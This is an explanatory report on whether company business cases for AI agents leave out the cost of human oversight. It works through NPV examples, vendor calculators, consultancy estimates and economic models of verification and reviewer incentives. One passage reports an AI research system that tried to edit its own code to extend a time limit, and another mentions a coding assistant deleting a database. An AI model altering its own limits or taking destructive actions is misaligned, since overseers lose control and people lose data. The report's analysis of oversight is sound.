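# Do company business cases for AI agents undercount the cost of overseeing them?

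## How a company decides whether automation pays

A business case is a document that compares a project's expected costs and benefits so that managers can decide whether to approve it. Companies now write them for AI agents, which are systems, usually built on large language models, that use other software to carry out tasks of several steps with little or no instruction between steps. The main benefit is often the money saved on the pay of people the company will no longer need. In early 2026 the payments company Block cut 40 per cent of its workforce and explicitly cited AI. TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?*, a trade article, lists several such cuts and attributes them to the premise that AI costs less than people. Whether that premise holds depends partly on how much the company still pays people to watch the agents, check their work and correct their mistakes.

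The manager who wants a project is usually responsible for its business case. *Identifying Multiple Dimensions of a Business Case* (Maes, Van Grembergen and De Haes, 2014) reviews research in which business-unit executives or a project sponsor develop the document. Finance staff supply the template and run the financial analysis, and senior managers, a steering committee or the board take part in the decision. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026), which sets out a stricter process for British government departments, separates three roles: the people who draft the case, a "senior responsible owner" who answers for both the case and the resulting project, and an approving authority, which may be an investment committee under the senior finance officer.

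This division of labour matters for costs that are easy to overlook. Maes and colleagues include persuading people and winning approval among the recognised purposes of a business case, and they warn that its writers may describe risks in order to persuade. A sponsor has little to gain from looking for more costs. Finance staff have more reason to look, but they may not know how the work is done.

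### The arithmetic of approval

The methods a firm uses to choose among investments go by the name of capital budgeting. The one that textbooks favour is net present value (NPV), which allows for the fact that money later is worth less than money now. At the 3.5 per cent rate that the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, prescribes, £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842 today. Analysts shrink each year's net gain in this way, add the results and subtract the initial outlay:

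NPV = −I + R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … + Rₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here I is the outlay, R₁ to Rₙ are each year's net gains (savings minus running costs), n is the number of years and r is the discount rate. A company commonly sets r at its cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders expect. Under the rule given by the textbook publisher OpenStax, the company accepts a project with a positive NPV and rejects one with a negative NPV.

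Other measures are simpler or more familiar. The payback period is the time a project takes to earn back its outlay. Return on investment, in its simplest form, is the project's total benefits minus the outlay, divided by the outlay. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which NPV is zero. Managers compare it with a hurdle rate, the minimum return the firm requires to approve a project.

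Take an invented agent project that costs £100,000 to set up and runs for three years, first without and then with £10,000 a year for checking its work:

| | Net saving per year | NPV at 9% | Payback | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking left out | £45,000 | +£13,900 | 2.2 years | 16.6% |
| Checking included | £35,000 | −£11,400 | 2.9 years | 2.5% |

The return falls sharply, while the payback period grows by about eight months. A firm that required only payback within three years would approve both versions, even though the second loses money once the cost of capital is included.

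Many firms rely on payback. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, surveyed chief financial officers, mostly in North America, in 2019 and 2020. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 77 per cent always or almost always used net present value (NPV), compared with 40 per cent of smaller companies, where payback was far more common. In written comments, officers cited shortages of funding, time or financial training.

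Graham also found that firms set hurdle rates of 15 per cent on average, while their capital costs them 9 per cent. *Sticky Discount Rates* reproduces a conference call for the first quarter of 2014 in which the software company Intuit gave nearly the same figures. The gap gives some protection against forgotten costs. The project in the table clears a 15 per cent hurdle as first forecast, and unforecast checking could cost about £5,500 a year before the project's NPV at 9 per cent fell below zero. British officials call this kind of break-even figure a switching value. But the gap also has to cover every other forecasting mistake, such as late delivery or disappointing savings, and Graham's officers gave reasons for it unrelated to supervision, such as scarce management time.

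His respondents also said that firms often use NPV to support a decision they have already made on strategic grounds. In those cases, a better estimate of oversight costs would change the figures but perhaps not the decision.

Analysts account for risk separately. They price an ordinary risk as an expected loss, its probability multiplied by its size, so a 2 per cent yearly chance of a £500,000 claim counts as £10,000 a year. Contingency is an allowance for the risks that remain after a firm has paid for precautions. In the UK government's Green Book, it consists of the value of the specific risks that nobody has prevented and what is left of an adjustment for optimism bias, planners' tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Officials are to base that adjustment on the average error in past forecasts for similar projects. A company installing its first agents has no such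 record for agents, and would have to use one from other firms or from older kinds of software. The method works poorly for tail risk, the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones. The Green Book warns that standard ranges, such as the cost that only one comparable project in ten exceeds, often miss such losses.

Total cost of ownership covers everything a system costs over its life, including running, maintaining and supervising it. Eric Helmer, chief technology officer of the software-support firm Rimini Street, told TechTarget that the total for AI should include data preparation, integration with other systems, change management, continuing operation and retraining of the model, and governance and compliance. EY's *What is the true cost of an AI agent?* (2026) lists seven cost headings, including human review and error correction. Most of these items reduce the net cash flow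 (R) for every year in the NPV formula, so a modest annual cost can make the NPV negative even when the purchase price looked low.

### What an agent does, and the work of overseeing it

Earlier office software mostly followed programmers' instructions. A payroll program applies the same formulas to every employee. Robotic process automation (RPA) follows fixed rules to operate other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. If the rules do not fit a case, the software robot stops or makes the same mistake every time, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it before launch.

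An agent starts from a goal. An agent told to settle the month's supplier invoices may read emails, match each invoice to an order, write to a supplier about a discrepancy and enter a payment, in a sequence that nobody fixed beforehand. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes agents by their discretion, because people who use them delegate the choice of procedure along with the task. Errors can therefore arise when the agent turns the goal into a plan or the plan into actions, and the final output may look fine in either case. The paper's example is the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments in testing ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the running time.

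Oversight cost is the total cost of the work people do to supervise an agent. For the invoice agent, somebody monitors it while it runs, in case it stalls or starts paying a supplier twice. Somebody also reviews finished work. The review rate is the share of completed tasks that a person checks, which might be every invoice or one in fifty. At the legal-technology company Litera, AI now generates nearly 70 per cent of the production code, and an engineer still has to review and approve every line, its chief technology officer told TechTarget. Invoices that the agent cannot or should not finish go to a person as escalations, and these are likely to be the awkward ones. Errors that slip through need rework, in which a clerk reverses the payment, apologises to the supplier and tries to find out what happened. The agent also needs maintenance, since a new model version or a redesigned supplier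 website can break what worked last month. Finally, staff have to keep records that let an auditor reconstruct who or what approved a payment.

Some oversight costs rise faster with volume than others. Monitoring and record systems may cost about the same for 1,200 invoices as for 1,000. Review cost depends on the number of tasks multiplied by the review rate and the minutes per check, so it rises with volume and falls only if managers decide to review less. Passi and Singh argue that an agent loses much of its practical value if people have to review every action. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because people grow complacent. A business case that assumes a low review rate therefore needs a separate reason for assuming that few errors will get through.

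### What would count as an undercount

A business case can undercount the cost of oversight by omitting it altogether. For example, the spreadsheet might have no line for escalations, perhaps because there were none in the vendor's demonstration.

A business case can also include the cost of oversight but set it too low. A company may forecast two minutes to check each invoice when the work takes six, or plan to cut the review rate after three months and still not dare to a year later. This error is harder to see from outside than a missing cost, because the document looks complete.

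An agent's mistake may harm someone outside the company, such as a customer who spends an afternoon getting a wrong bill corrected or a supplier who has to wait for payment. Officials who follow the UK government's Green Book have to consider significant costs to households and other businesses. A private company's net present value (NPV) calculation counts only the company's own cash flows, so its business case can be accurate by that standard and still leave out a real loss. Some outside costs come back to the company as lost customers or legal claims, and those belong in the forecast. Mistakes can also harm employees. Passi and Singh point out that an employee with formal responsibility for an agent may take the blame for failures they had no practical means of preventing.

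The relevant figure is always the net cost of oversight, because the people whom agents replace also had supervisors, made mistakes and passed difficult cases upwards. For this reason, British officials must keep "business as usual" in the detailed comparison as the benchmark for every alternative. Suppose that correcting an agent's errors costs £30,000 a year and correcting the clerks' errors used to cost £25,000. A business case that ignored both would undercount by only £5,000. If the clerks' errors had cost £40,000, ignoring both would have made the agent look worse than it was. A fair comparison has to measure the old process as carefully as the new one, but firms may never have recorded what their staff's mistakes cost.

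Business cases can also undercount benefits. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told TechTarget about a hospital that automated insurance paperwork that had taken up 20 per cent of nurses' time. The nurses spent the freed time with patients, so counting only salary savings would have shown no benefit. The anecdote includes no financial figures, but it suggests that a business case may omit a large oversight cost and still support the right decision, because it may omit benefits too.

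### The evidence that would settle the question

Ideally, a researcher would compare the approved forecasts for many agent projects with audited results from a few years later, using the same cost categories. The sample would include projects that companies had cancelled or quietly scaled back, since companies prefer to publicise successes. It would also record what supervision and errors cost before each company introduced agents. The researcher could then calculate the average undercount, identify which categories caused it and count how many approvals accurate forecasts would have reversed.

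For corporate plans in general, Graham in 2022 still treated something close to such a dataset as an ambition: a study that would obtain the actual planning forecasts of a panel of firms over many years and link them to how the firms allocated capital. Some of the raw material is public. Since 11 June 2025, every project in the British government's portfolio of major projects has had to publish a business case within four months of Treasury approval, and the UK government's *Business case publications* page collects them. However, these are forecasts for very large public projects, and they would still need to be matched with audited outcomes.

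Companies could compare their forecasts with the results themselves. Ward, Daniel and Peppard (2008) write in *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments* that a good business case provides, among other things, a basis for reviewing the finished investment. Companies seem to fall short of this. The survey in *Achieving strategic benefits from business IT projects* showed that organisations use the business case much less once they have approval to proceed. A company that never returns to its forecast cannot report how wrong it was. Maes and colleagues found that research on the later use of business cases was "still in its infancy".

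Any evidence short of a full match is indirect. Published templates, calculators and vendor studies show which cost lines analysts include, but not what firms went on to spend. Economic theory can predict when the cost of checking will cancel out a saving. Earlier computer systems, offshoring contracts and software robots have longer records, but that technology behaved more predictably. Histories of companies that removed staff and met the costs afterwards probably over-represent failures, because failures make news. Timed studies measure how long people take to check and correct AI output, and surveys collect what executives and workers believe they spend. Court awards and insurance premiums put prices on some of the losses that yearly budgets seldom include.

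## What business cases for AI agents include

Companies rarely publish the business cases they used to approve AI agents. But consultants publish advice on how to write a business case, and vendors offer calculators and sponsored studies that a manager can copy into a proposal.

### Seven costs in several budgets

The most direct claim that companies leave costs out comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY. EY's *Unlocking agentic value*, a white paper from 2026, divides the cost of an agent into seven parts:

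1. Tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of a model.
2. Subscriptions and licences.
3. Platform infrastructure, much of it cloud computing.
4. Governance, which includes human review, security, audit procedures and liability insurance.
5. Organisational change, such as retraining staff, redesigning jobs and negotiating with unions.
6. Expected failure and recovery, from correcting false output to repairing a damaged reputation.
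7. Possible future taxes on agents.

According to EY, most companies include only the first three costs in their business cases, and the rest often emerge later, as the agents spread. If so, the typical business case has no entry for oversight, error or liability. It also leaves out the seventh cost, but that cost does not exist yet, so omitting it is not a mistake. EY reports no sample or method for its claim. Its shorter article from July 2026 does not repeat the claim and says only that many organisations are just beginning to factor in the cost of failure. EY also sells consulting, and the white paper urges companies to appoint a "Head of Agent Economics". The claim is best read as the impression of consultants who have seen many budgets, which is some evidence but not a measurement.

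The white paper is more useful on why a sponsor might miss these costs. Tokens appear on the model vendor's invoice, but review and controls fall under the headcount of the risk and compliance departments, retraining falls under human resources, and failures don't appear anywhere until there is an incident. A customer-service manager who collects the invoices may never see the hours that compliance staff spend reading the agent's transcripts. If the staff fit those hours in among other work, they may not raise the company's spending until the department asks for another post.

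EY recommends preventing the worst failures, such as a coding assistant deleting a core database, because it considers them too catastrophic to price. It advises companies to write-protect important systems and have a person approve any irreversible action. That is sensible, but it replaces a rare loss with a daily expense, so a business case that assumes the loss won't happen has to include the cost of the person who approves these actions.

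### A large cost that may not change the decision

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that for an agent doing customer-service work in a bank, human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of variable running costs, which rise with each task. Tokens frequently account for only 20 to 25 per cent, so a bank that budgeted for tokens alone would leave out about three-quarters of the variable cost. Oversight is expensive partly because specialists in risk and in the business itself tend to do it. When the agent onboards new customers, McKinsey expects these specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of its runs.

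Yet in the same article, the full cost of opening an account falls from about $50–150 per customer to about $10–30. The lower range includes the cost of five to seven agents, several conventional systems and two to four teams of people to oversee the work.

At the middle of each range, the cost falls from $100 to $20. Oversight might make up three-quarters of that $20, though this is probably too high because some of the cost is fixed. A business case that left out oversight would then put the new cost at $5 and the saving at $95, when the true saving is $80. It would miss 75 per cent of the new cost and overstate the saving by 19 per cent, and the bank would be right to approve the project either way.

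The case for the agent is weaker at the unfavourable ends of the ranges. If the cost per task falls only from $50 to $30, the real saving is $20, but leaving out oversight would make it look like $42.50. A bank with heavy set-up costs might then approve a project it should have refused. Whether oversight is affordable depends largely on how expensive the human work was to begin with. Spending $15 a task on oversight can still leave a large saving on a $100 onboarding, but it is five times the cost of a phone enquiry that a clerk settles for $3.

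McKinsey built the onboarding illustration from "standard benchmarks", not a bank's accounts, so it shows that a project can still make financial sense when oversight is fully counted, but not how many do. The firm also advises companies on installing agents, so it has an interest in favorable results. Its figures on volume are also favorable, because much of the cost is fixed. One conversational agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises that only to $15,000–20,000. But McKinsey warns that agents in use often need adjusting every couple of days, a recurring expense that few people would guess from a vendor's price list.

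### The cost of a successful task

The AI company OpenAI has published a formula with a place for oversight. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, tells other finance chiefs to add up the full cost of the work, including employee time, human review, retries and rework, and to divide by the number of tasks that met the required standard:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of successful tasks

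Suppose an agent processes 1,000 supplier invoices at 30 cents each, or $300. A clerk paid $30 an hour spends three minutes checking each of 200 invoices, which adds $300, and 15 minutes correcting each of 80, which adds $600. The total is $1,200. If 960 invoices end up right, each of those has cost $1.25, about four times the 30 cents the vendor charges.

The formula's weakness is that it gives every failure the same weight. In the example, the 40 bad invoices raise the average cost by five cents, whether they led to a few late payments or sent $50,000 to a fraudster. The formula even counts an unnoticed error as a success. Anyone using it in a business case would have to add expected losses separately.

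Friar uses it to argue that an expensive model that gets a task right the first time can cost less overall than a cheap one whose work needs checking and redoing. That is plausible, and it also helps OpenAI sell its more expensive models. Still, one of the largest sellers of AI is telling its customers to count review and rework, so a company can hardly claim to be unaware of those costs.

### Templates, line by line

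Vendors' templates give managers less help. The business-software company Salesforce offers an online return calculator for Agentforce, its agent product. It also paid the research firm Forrester for *The Total Economic Impact Of Agentforce For Customer Service* (2025), which combines the experience of six interviewed customers into one imaginary company. Microsoft paid for a similar Forrester study, *The Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), based on eight interviewees and a survey of 420 people. Oracle's *The Business Value Dashboard* (2026) describes a tool that reports the savings from agents already in use. The British government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), included here for comparison with the vendors' material, guides officials on estimating the benefits side of a business case.

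| | Reviewing finished work | Cases passed to staff | Errors and rework | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce calculator | None | None | None | None |
| Forrester, for Salesforce | None; a quarter of one employee manages the agents | Staff time, at a reduced rate | None | None |
| Forrester, for Microsoft | None; three programme staff, whose duties include governance | None | None | None |
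| Oracle dashboard | None | None; planned | None | None |
| *Digital and Data Benefits framework* | None | Caseworkers and call-centre staff, in the cost per transaction | Change in the number of errors × cost of each | Effect of errors on users, but not appeals |

In the customer-service part of the Salesforce calculator, a manager enters the number of service staff, their average pay, the cases each handles in a day and the share of cases that agents should handle by the third year. The calculator counts that share of the payroll as the saving and about 30 cents per case handled by an agent as the cost. For 50 employees who earn $48,000 each and handle 500,000 cases a year in total, each case moved to an agent saves $4.80 and costs $0.30. The calculator has no input for cases that go wrong. Salesforce discloses that the result excludes licences and implementation. Another part of the calculator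 estimates the profit from extra loans when an agent guides borrowers, at a cost of 50 cents an application. It has no input for cases where the agent misinforms a borrower about a fee.

Forrester's study for Salesforce is more careful, and its published tables can be used to test how much the missing cost lines matter. The imaginary company has 50 service staff and 500,000 cases in the first year. The agent resolves a quarter of them on its own, rising to 35 per cent by the third year. Salesforce's charges again come to 30 cents a case, and managing the agents takes a quarter of one employee's time, which costs $32,750 a year. The six real companies reported needing between a twentieth and three-quarters of an employee's time for this. Over three years, the project has a net present value (NPV) of $2.2 million and a return of 396 per cent.

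On Forrester's figures, the company could spend a further $5.75 on checking every case the agent settles before the NPV fell to zero. At the study's wage of $23 an hour, that pays for 15 minutes of an employee's time. Employees used to spend eight minutes on a whole case, so the company could have a person redo all of the agent's work and still come out ahead.

But 69 per cent of the first year's savings come from cases that the agent does not settle. Forrester assumes that the agent's preliminary questions halve the handling time of these cases and that automatic summaries save another two minutes. The eight-minute average, though, includes the easy cases that the agent now settles, so the cases left for staff are likely to take longer. Without any savings on the cases left for staff, the NPV drops to about $450,000, and three minutes of checking for each case the agent settles would eliminate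 it.

Forrester adjusts for risk by cutting the benefits by 15 per cent and raising the costs by 10 to 15 per cent. The cost increase is a percentage of the listed costs, so it adds only about $20,000 a year, however much the list omits. The choice of interviewees may matter more. Salesforce supplied the names, and several of the companies had joined early trials and received discounted professional help with installation. Forrester kept editorial control, but Salesforce was unlikely to have named customers who had removed the product because they were dissatisfied.

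A business case with no separate line for oversight may still include some of its cost. One company in the study measured how long its staff spent finishing up after each call, and found that the agent had cut this time by 30 per cent. If staff were correcting the agent's summaries during that time, the measurement already includes the corrections. Similarly, a customer whose problem the agent failed to solve may ring back and be counted as another case. Neither the after-call time nor the number of cases would include the hours of a compliance officer in another department, or a refund that went to the wrong person.

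The Microsoft study is larger, but uncounted checking could erase its net benefit more easily than its totals suggest. Forrester estimates benefits of $44.5 million against costs of $20.2 million over three years, for a company with 10,000 employees. Three people run the agent programme at a cost of $405,600 a year, and Forrester projects that the agents will generate 7.5 million messages a month by the third year. An extra cost of about $9.75 million a year would reduce the NPV to zero. At the study's average pay, that is the time of 110 people, or less than half an hour a week from each employee. Employees could plausibly spend that long reading and correcting what agents produce. However, the forecast labour saving comes only from 158 posts that the company leaves vacant, so checking could use some of the time that agents free elsewhere without changing the forecast.

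Oracle's dashboard matters because its results feed into later business cases. Whoever builds an agent estimates how many minutes or dollars each run saves, and the software multiplies that estimate by the number of runs. In Oracle's example, 50,000 runs a month at ten minutes each add up to 100,000 hours saved a year. A run still counts as saving ten minutes if the agent gives up halfway and hands the job to a person. Oracle plans to separate successful runs from those that needed human intervention, and concedes that this would give a "more honest picture" of the savings. Meanwhile, it encourages customers to use the dashboard in investment discussions.

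Buyers appear to have started noticing the cost of oversight. Gartner, a research firm with both buyers and sellers among its clients, wrote *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) for the heads of technology companies. It warns those who promised full autonomy that customers are auditing how human oversight affects the job cuts they expected. It also recommends metrics that "redefine ROI in your favor". Gartner's summary has no figures, but vendors would probably not need this advice if their agents required as little oversight as promised.

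The British guidance covers errors better than it covers checking. For time savings, the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* has officials list the tasks AI will affect, estimate the time staff now spend on them and value the time saved at average salaries. No step subtracts the time spent checking the output. For errors, officials subtract the number after automation from the number before it and multiply the result by the cost of reprocessing each error. They can do the same calculation for the effect on the public. The guidance acknowledges that automated tools sometimes make more wrong decisions than people do, in which case the formula gives a negative benefit. It is the only entry in the table that compares the errors of the old and new processes.

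A separate calculation in the framework, for moving services online, excludes the cost of appeals from the cost per transaction. A service that made more bad decisions and so faced more appeals would look no more expensive by that measure.

Public bodies can also leave the calculations to the supplier. The framework presents Derby City Council's telephone assistant, which handles 45 per cent of the council's incoming calls, as a success. The council then commissioned its AI supplier to compile further business cases, which identified savings of at least £12.25 million. The supplier may well have known the technology best, but it also stood to gain from approval and had little reason to look for costs in the council's other departments.

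### Whether high hurdle rates make up for forgotten costs

A finance director might answer that a business case doesn't need a complete list of costs, because the gap Graham found between hurdle rates and the cost of capital already roughly allows for any costs the sponsor forgot.

The size of that charge is easy to work out. Take a project with an outlay I and equal net savings every year for n years, which only just clears the hurdle rate h. If capital costs k, the largest forgotten yearly cost that the project can bear without losing money is

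I × [1/A(h, n) − 1/A(k, n)]

where A(r, n) = (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)/r is today's value of £1 a year for n years. With a hurdle of 15 per cent and capital at 9 per cent, this comes to about 4 per cent of the outlay each year, whether the project lasts three, five or ten years. For a three-year project it equals about a tenth of the forecast savings.

The protection from a hurdle rate is therefore large for a £10 million machine, which could absorb more than £400,000 a year in forgotten maintenance. But companies often pay for agents by use, with very little upfront. The imaginary company in Forrester's Salesforce study spends about $40,500 before launch. If a project with that outlay only just cleared the hurdle, it could absorb about $1,700 a year in forgotten costs, enough for an hour and a half of one employee's time each week. That amount depends on the capital tied up, so it would stay the same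 even as more cases raised the cost of oversight.

Changing the discount rate on the study's own forecast has a similarly small effect. Forrester uses 10 per cent and reports that organisations typically use between 8 and 16 per cent. Raising the rate to 15 per cent lowers the NPV from $2.24 million to $2.05 million.

The British adjustment for optimism bias changes the forecast costs and benefits directly. For software projects without good data on past errors, the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* has officials start by adding 200 per cent to the costs and cutting the benefits by 54 per cent. They then reduce both adjustments as the team shows that it has dealt with particular risks. Applying the starting adjustments to Forrester's figures for Salesforce, before Forrester's own risk allowances, turns a gain of more than $2 million into a loss of about $7,000. In the framework's worked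 example, good risk management shrinks the adjustments to 28.6 per cent for costs and 7 per cent for benefits. With those smaller adjustments, the Salesforce NPV would be about $2.4 million, higher than Forrester's own figure. The result therefore depends on how much credit a team gets for managing risk. The method also counts the cost of reducing a risk as a project cost, so a department that claims credit for human review has to budget for the reviewers.

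A short payback limit would protect a company better than a high hurdle rate. A three-year project that barely met a one-year payback limit could lose 60 per cent of its forecast savings before its NPV at 9 per cent fell below zero. Few AI projects seem to face such a limit. In a survey included in Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence* (March 2026), 62 per cent of executives said a typical AI project took two to four years to reach a satisfactory return.

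Deloitte calls setting a hurdle rate for AI "no easy task" and suggests that finance chiefs fund it more like research, with small trials and a decision after each stage. Trials could show what oversight costs before a company commits, if someone records the hours spent on it. In the same article, Deloitte says that some department heads put too much effort into winning the first approval, and that some finance chiefs never check the results afterward.

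A higher hurdle rate does not correct that habit and may encourage it. In the previous section's hypothetical project, leaving out the cost of checking the agent's work raised the forecast return from 2.5 to 16.6 per cent. With a hurdle rate of 15 per cent, the company would approve the project only if its sponsor left that cost out.

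## What economic theory predicts

Suppose a company employs twenty clerks, who settle 200,000 cases a year at a total cost of $1.2 million, or $6 a case. A supplier offers to replace them with an agent that costs $600,000 to build and $120,000 a year to run. The company expects to use the agent for five years and discounts future cash flows at 10 per cent. These hypothetical figures show how much each omitted cost changes the projected savings. Economists have theories about why a company might leave such costs out.

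### One project, four forecasts

The simplest business case compares the clerks' pay with the price of the agent. The company saves $1.08 million a year. At a 10 per cent discount rate, $1 a year for five years is worth $3.79 today, so the net present value is $1.08 million × 3.79 − $0.6 million, or about $3.5 million.

The next step is to add the cost of oversight. The agent gets 3 per cent of cases wrong, which is 6,000 errors a year. People check a random 15 per cent of all cases, at $5 per case. That sample contains about 900 of the errors, and the reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, or 540. Each caught error costs $15 to correct. The other 5,460 go uncaught and cost $80 each in refunds, complaints and corrections. Two technicians keep the agent working.

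| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 30,000 cases × $5 | $150,000 |
| Missed errors | 5,460 × $80 | $436,800 |
| Caught errors | 540 × $15 | $8,100 |
| Maintenance staff | 2 × $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | | $834,900 |

These costs bring the NPV down to $0.33 million, less than a tenth of the first forecast. But the clerks made mistakes too. If 2 per cent of their cases went wrong at $80 each, the company was losing $320,000 a year, and it was paying supervisors another $180,000. Counting both amounts as savings from the agent raises the NPV to $2.2 million.

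Finally, suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, perhaps by sending thousands of customers' records to the wrong people. The expected loss is $200,000 a year.

| Costs and savings counted so far | Net saving per year | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' pay, building and running the agent | $1,080,000 | $3.49m |
| + review, errors and maintenance | $245,100 | $0.33m |
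| + clerks' errors and supervisors | $745,100 | $2.22m |
| + chance of a $20m loss | $545,100 | $1.47m |

The first forecast is $2 million too high but still leads to the right decision. A half-corrected forecast can do more harm. If a cautious finance department counted everything that might go wrong with the agent but nothing that already went wrong with the clerks, it would get an NPV of −$0.43 million and reject a good project.

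The result is sensitive to the agent's error rate. With everything else unchanged, the last NPV in the table falls to zero at an error rate of about 5.6 per cent, less than double the forecast. The table's last NPV is also an average, which no single company would actually earn. In about 95 per cent of cases, the $20 million loss does not happen within five years and the project earns $2.2 million. In the rest, the company loses several times what the project could have earned. A company that looked only at its own experience would probably conclude that it had been right to ignore the risk.

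### When checking a case pays

Checking a case is worth the money if

cost of the check < error rate × detection rate × loss averted

Catching an error averts a loss of $65, the difference between the $80 cost of a missed error and the $15 cost of a caught one. A random check costs $5 but averts only 0.03 × 0.60 × $65 = $1.17 on average. The company in the example would save about $115,000 a year by checking nothing, which would raise the final NPV from $1.47 million to $1.90 million. Random checks would break even only if the agent got nearly 13 per cent of cases wrong, or if each missed error cost about $293.

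A company can do better by choosing which cases to check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. How well this works for an agent depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. In the example, a $5 check would pay for itself only if the 15 per cent of cases that people check contained at least about 64 per cent of all errors, and they won't if the agent tends to be wrong when it is confident.

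Random checks also let the company estimate its error rate, a benefit that the $1.17 leaves out. The estimate will be too low because reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 540 errors in 30,000 cases, they will report a rate of 1.8 per cent, and a forecast based on that figure would leave out 2,400 errors a year. The company could plant a few errors to measure the share that reviewers miss.

Random checks are also good at finding a mistake that the agent repeats. If it starts misreading a new tax code, each bad case has a 9 per cent chance of being both selected and spotted, so the chance that fifty go unnoticed is under 1 per cent. Random checks do little to prevent a disaster that begins with a single case. Even if a check were as likely to stop the $20 million loss as to catch any other error, that would add only 60 cents to the check's value.

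### Cheap work, expensive verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around a similar comparison. The cost of automating a task is

c_A = i / K

where i is how hard the task is to automate and K is the available computing power, scaled up by accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time it takes for an error to show itself and S is the reviewer's experience. A programmer knows within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a purchase was wise, and somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Firms automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it when c_H is below a budget B.

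More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task (c_A) but not the cost of verifying it (c_H). The model therefore predicts a growing group of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Whether the twenty clerks' work belongs in that zone depends on B, which the paper describes as either the most anyone would pay for safety or the economic value of the task. A $5 check is affordable if B is the $6 that the company used to pay for a case, but not if B is the $1.17 that the check is worth. A company that wants to maximise profit will use the lower figure.

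A random check may be worth even less to the company if customers bear part of the loss. Suppose the company bears only $20 of the $80 lost on a missed error, and customers bear the other $60 in wasted time and wrong bills. A random check is then worth 9 cents to the company, and unchecked errors cost its customers about $330,000 a year. This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment privately rational. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such losses. In this example, full liability would give the company a good reason to want a more accurate agent, but it still wouldn't make random checks worth $5.

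The model also predicts that verification will become more expensive over time, because people learn to recognise bad work by doing the work themselves. Without new practice, S shrinks by a fixed proportion each year. If the company dismisses its clerks and its reviewers' skill fades by 10 per cent a year, a check that costs $5 at the start will cost about $8 by the end of the fifth year. This would reduce the NPV by only about $190,000, because the company checks so few cases. The effect would be far larger for a law firm in which a partner reads every document. A firm that can hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere would avoid the problem for a while.

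Companies will be tempted to use a second AI system to check the agent's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker trained on similar data will share the agent's blind spots, and their model includes a large penalty for this, though they assume its size rather than measure it. Ignoring false alarms, an automated check costing two cents a case would pay for itself in the example if it caught just over 1 per cent of the errors, so even a checker with many of the same blind spots could be worth having. The danger is in using it instead of people on cases that could cause a large loss.

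The model is a better guide to which way costs are moving than to whether a particular project will lose money. It counts agents' work as productive only where verification is affordable, and assumes the rest creates waste and hidden risk. But in the example, most unchecked cases are right, and the company saves money on them.

The model's central prediction, that the gap will widen, would be wrong if better tools cut the human time needed to verify a task as fast as the price of agents falls, with no rise in undetected errors. A company would see this in its accounts as oversight taking up a falling share of agent spending. McKinsey's high estimate for a bank agent fits the model, but it covers only one year, so it can't show whether the gap is widening.

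### Paying people to stay alert

A forecast of $5 a check also assumes that the reviewer actually examines the work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes harder to ensure as AI improves. In their "human-AI contracting paradox", a reviewer can approve whatever the AI produces and nearly always be right.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Say that reading a case carefully costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort, which the company cannot observe, and that the company pays a bonus R whenever the final result is correct. Care changes the result only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices, so it raises the expected bonus by R × error rate × detection rate. The reviewer will bother only if

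R ≥ $1 / (error rate × detection rate)

At an error rate of 3 per cent and a detection rate of 60 per cent, the bonus has to be about $56. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.3 per cent, the bonus has to be $556. Since nearly every result is correct, the company pays the bonus nearly every time. For the 30,000 checks in the example, the smaller bonus would cost about $1.6 million a year, more than the clerks cost.

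Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that with a simple bonus and a risk-neutral reviewer, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on whether results are correct, the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Ordinary spot checks do not help, because a lazy reviewer will pass almost all of them. Comparing one reviewer's answers with another's does not help either.

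Few companies would pay such bonuses. According to a partly AI-written summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect managers to delay adopting the AI, to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Relying on the AI entirely produces an undercount if the business case still includes the benefit of human review, because it is then based on reviewers catching 60 per cent of errors when they catch almost none.

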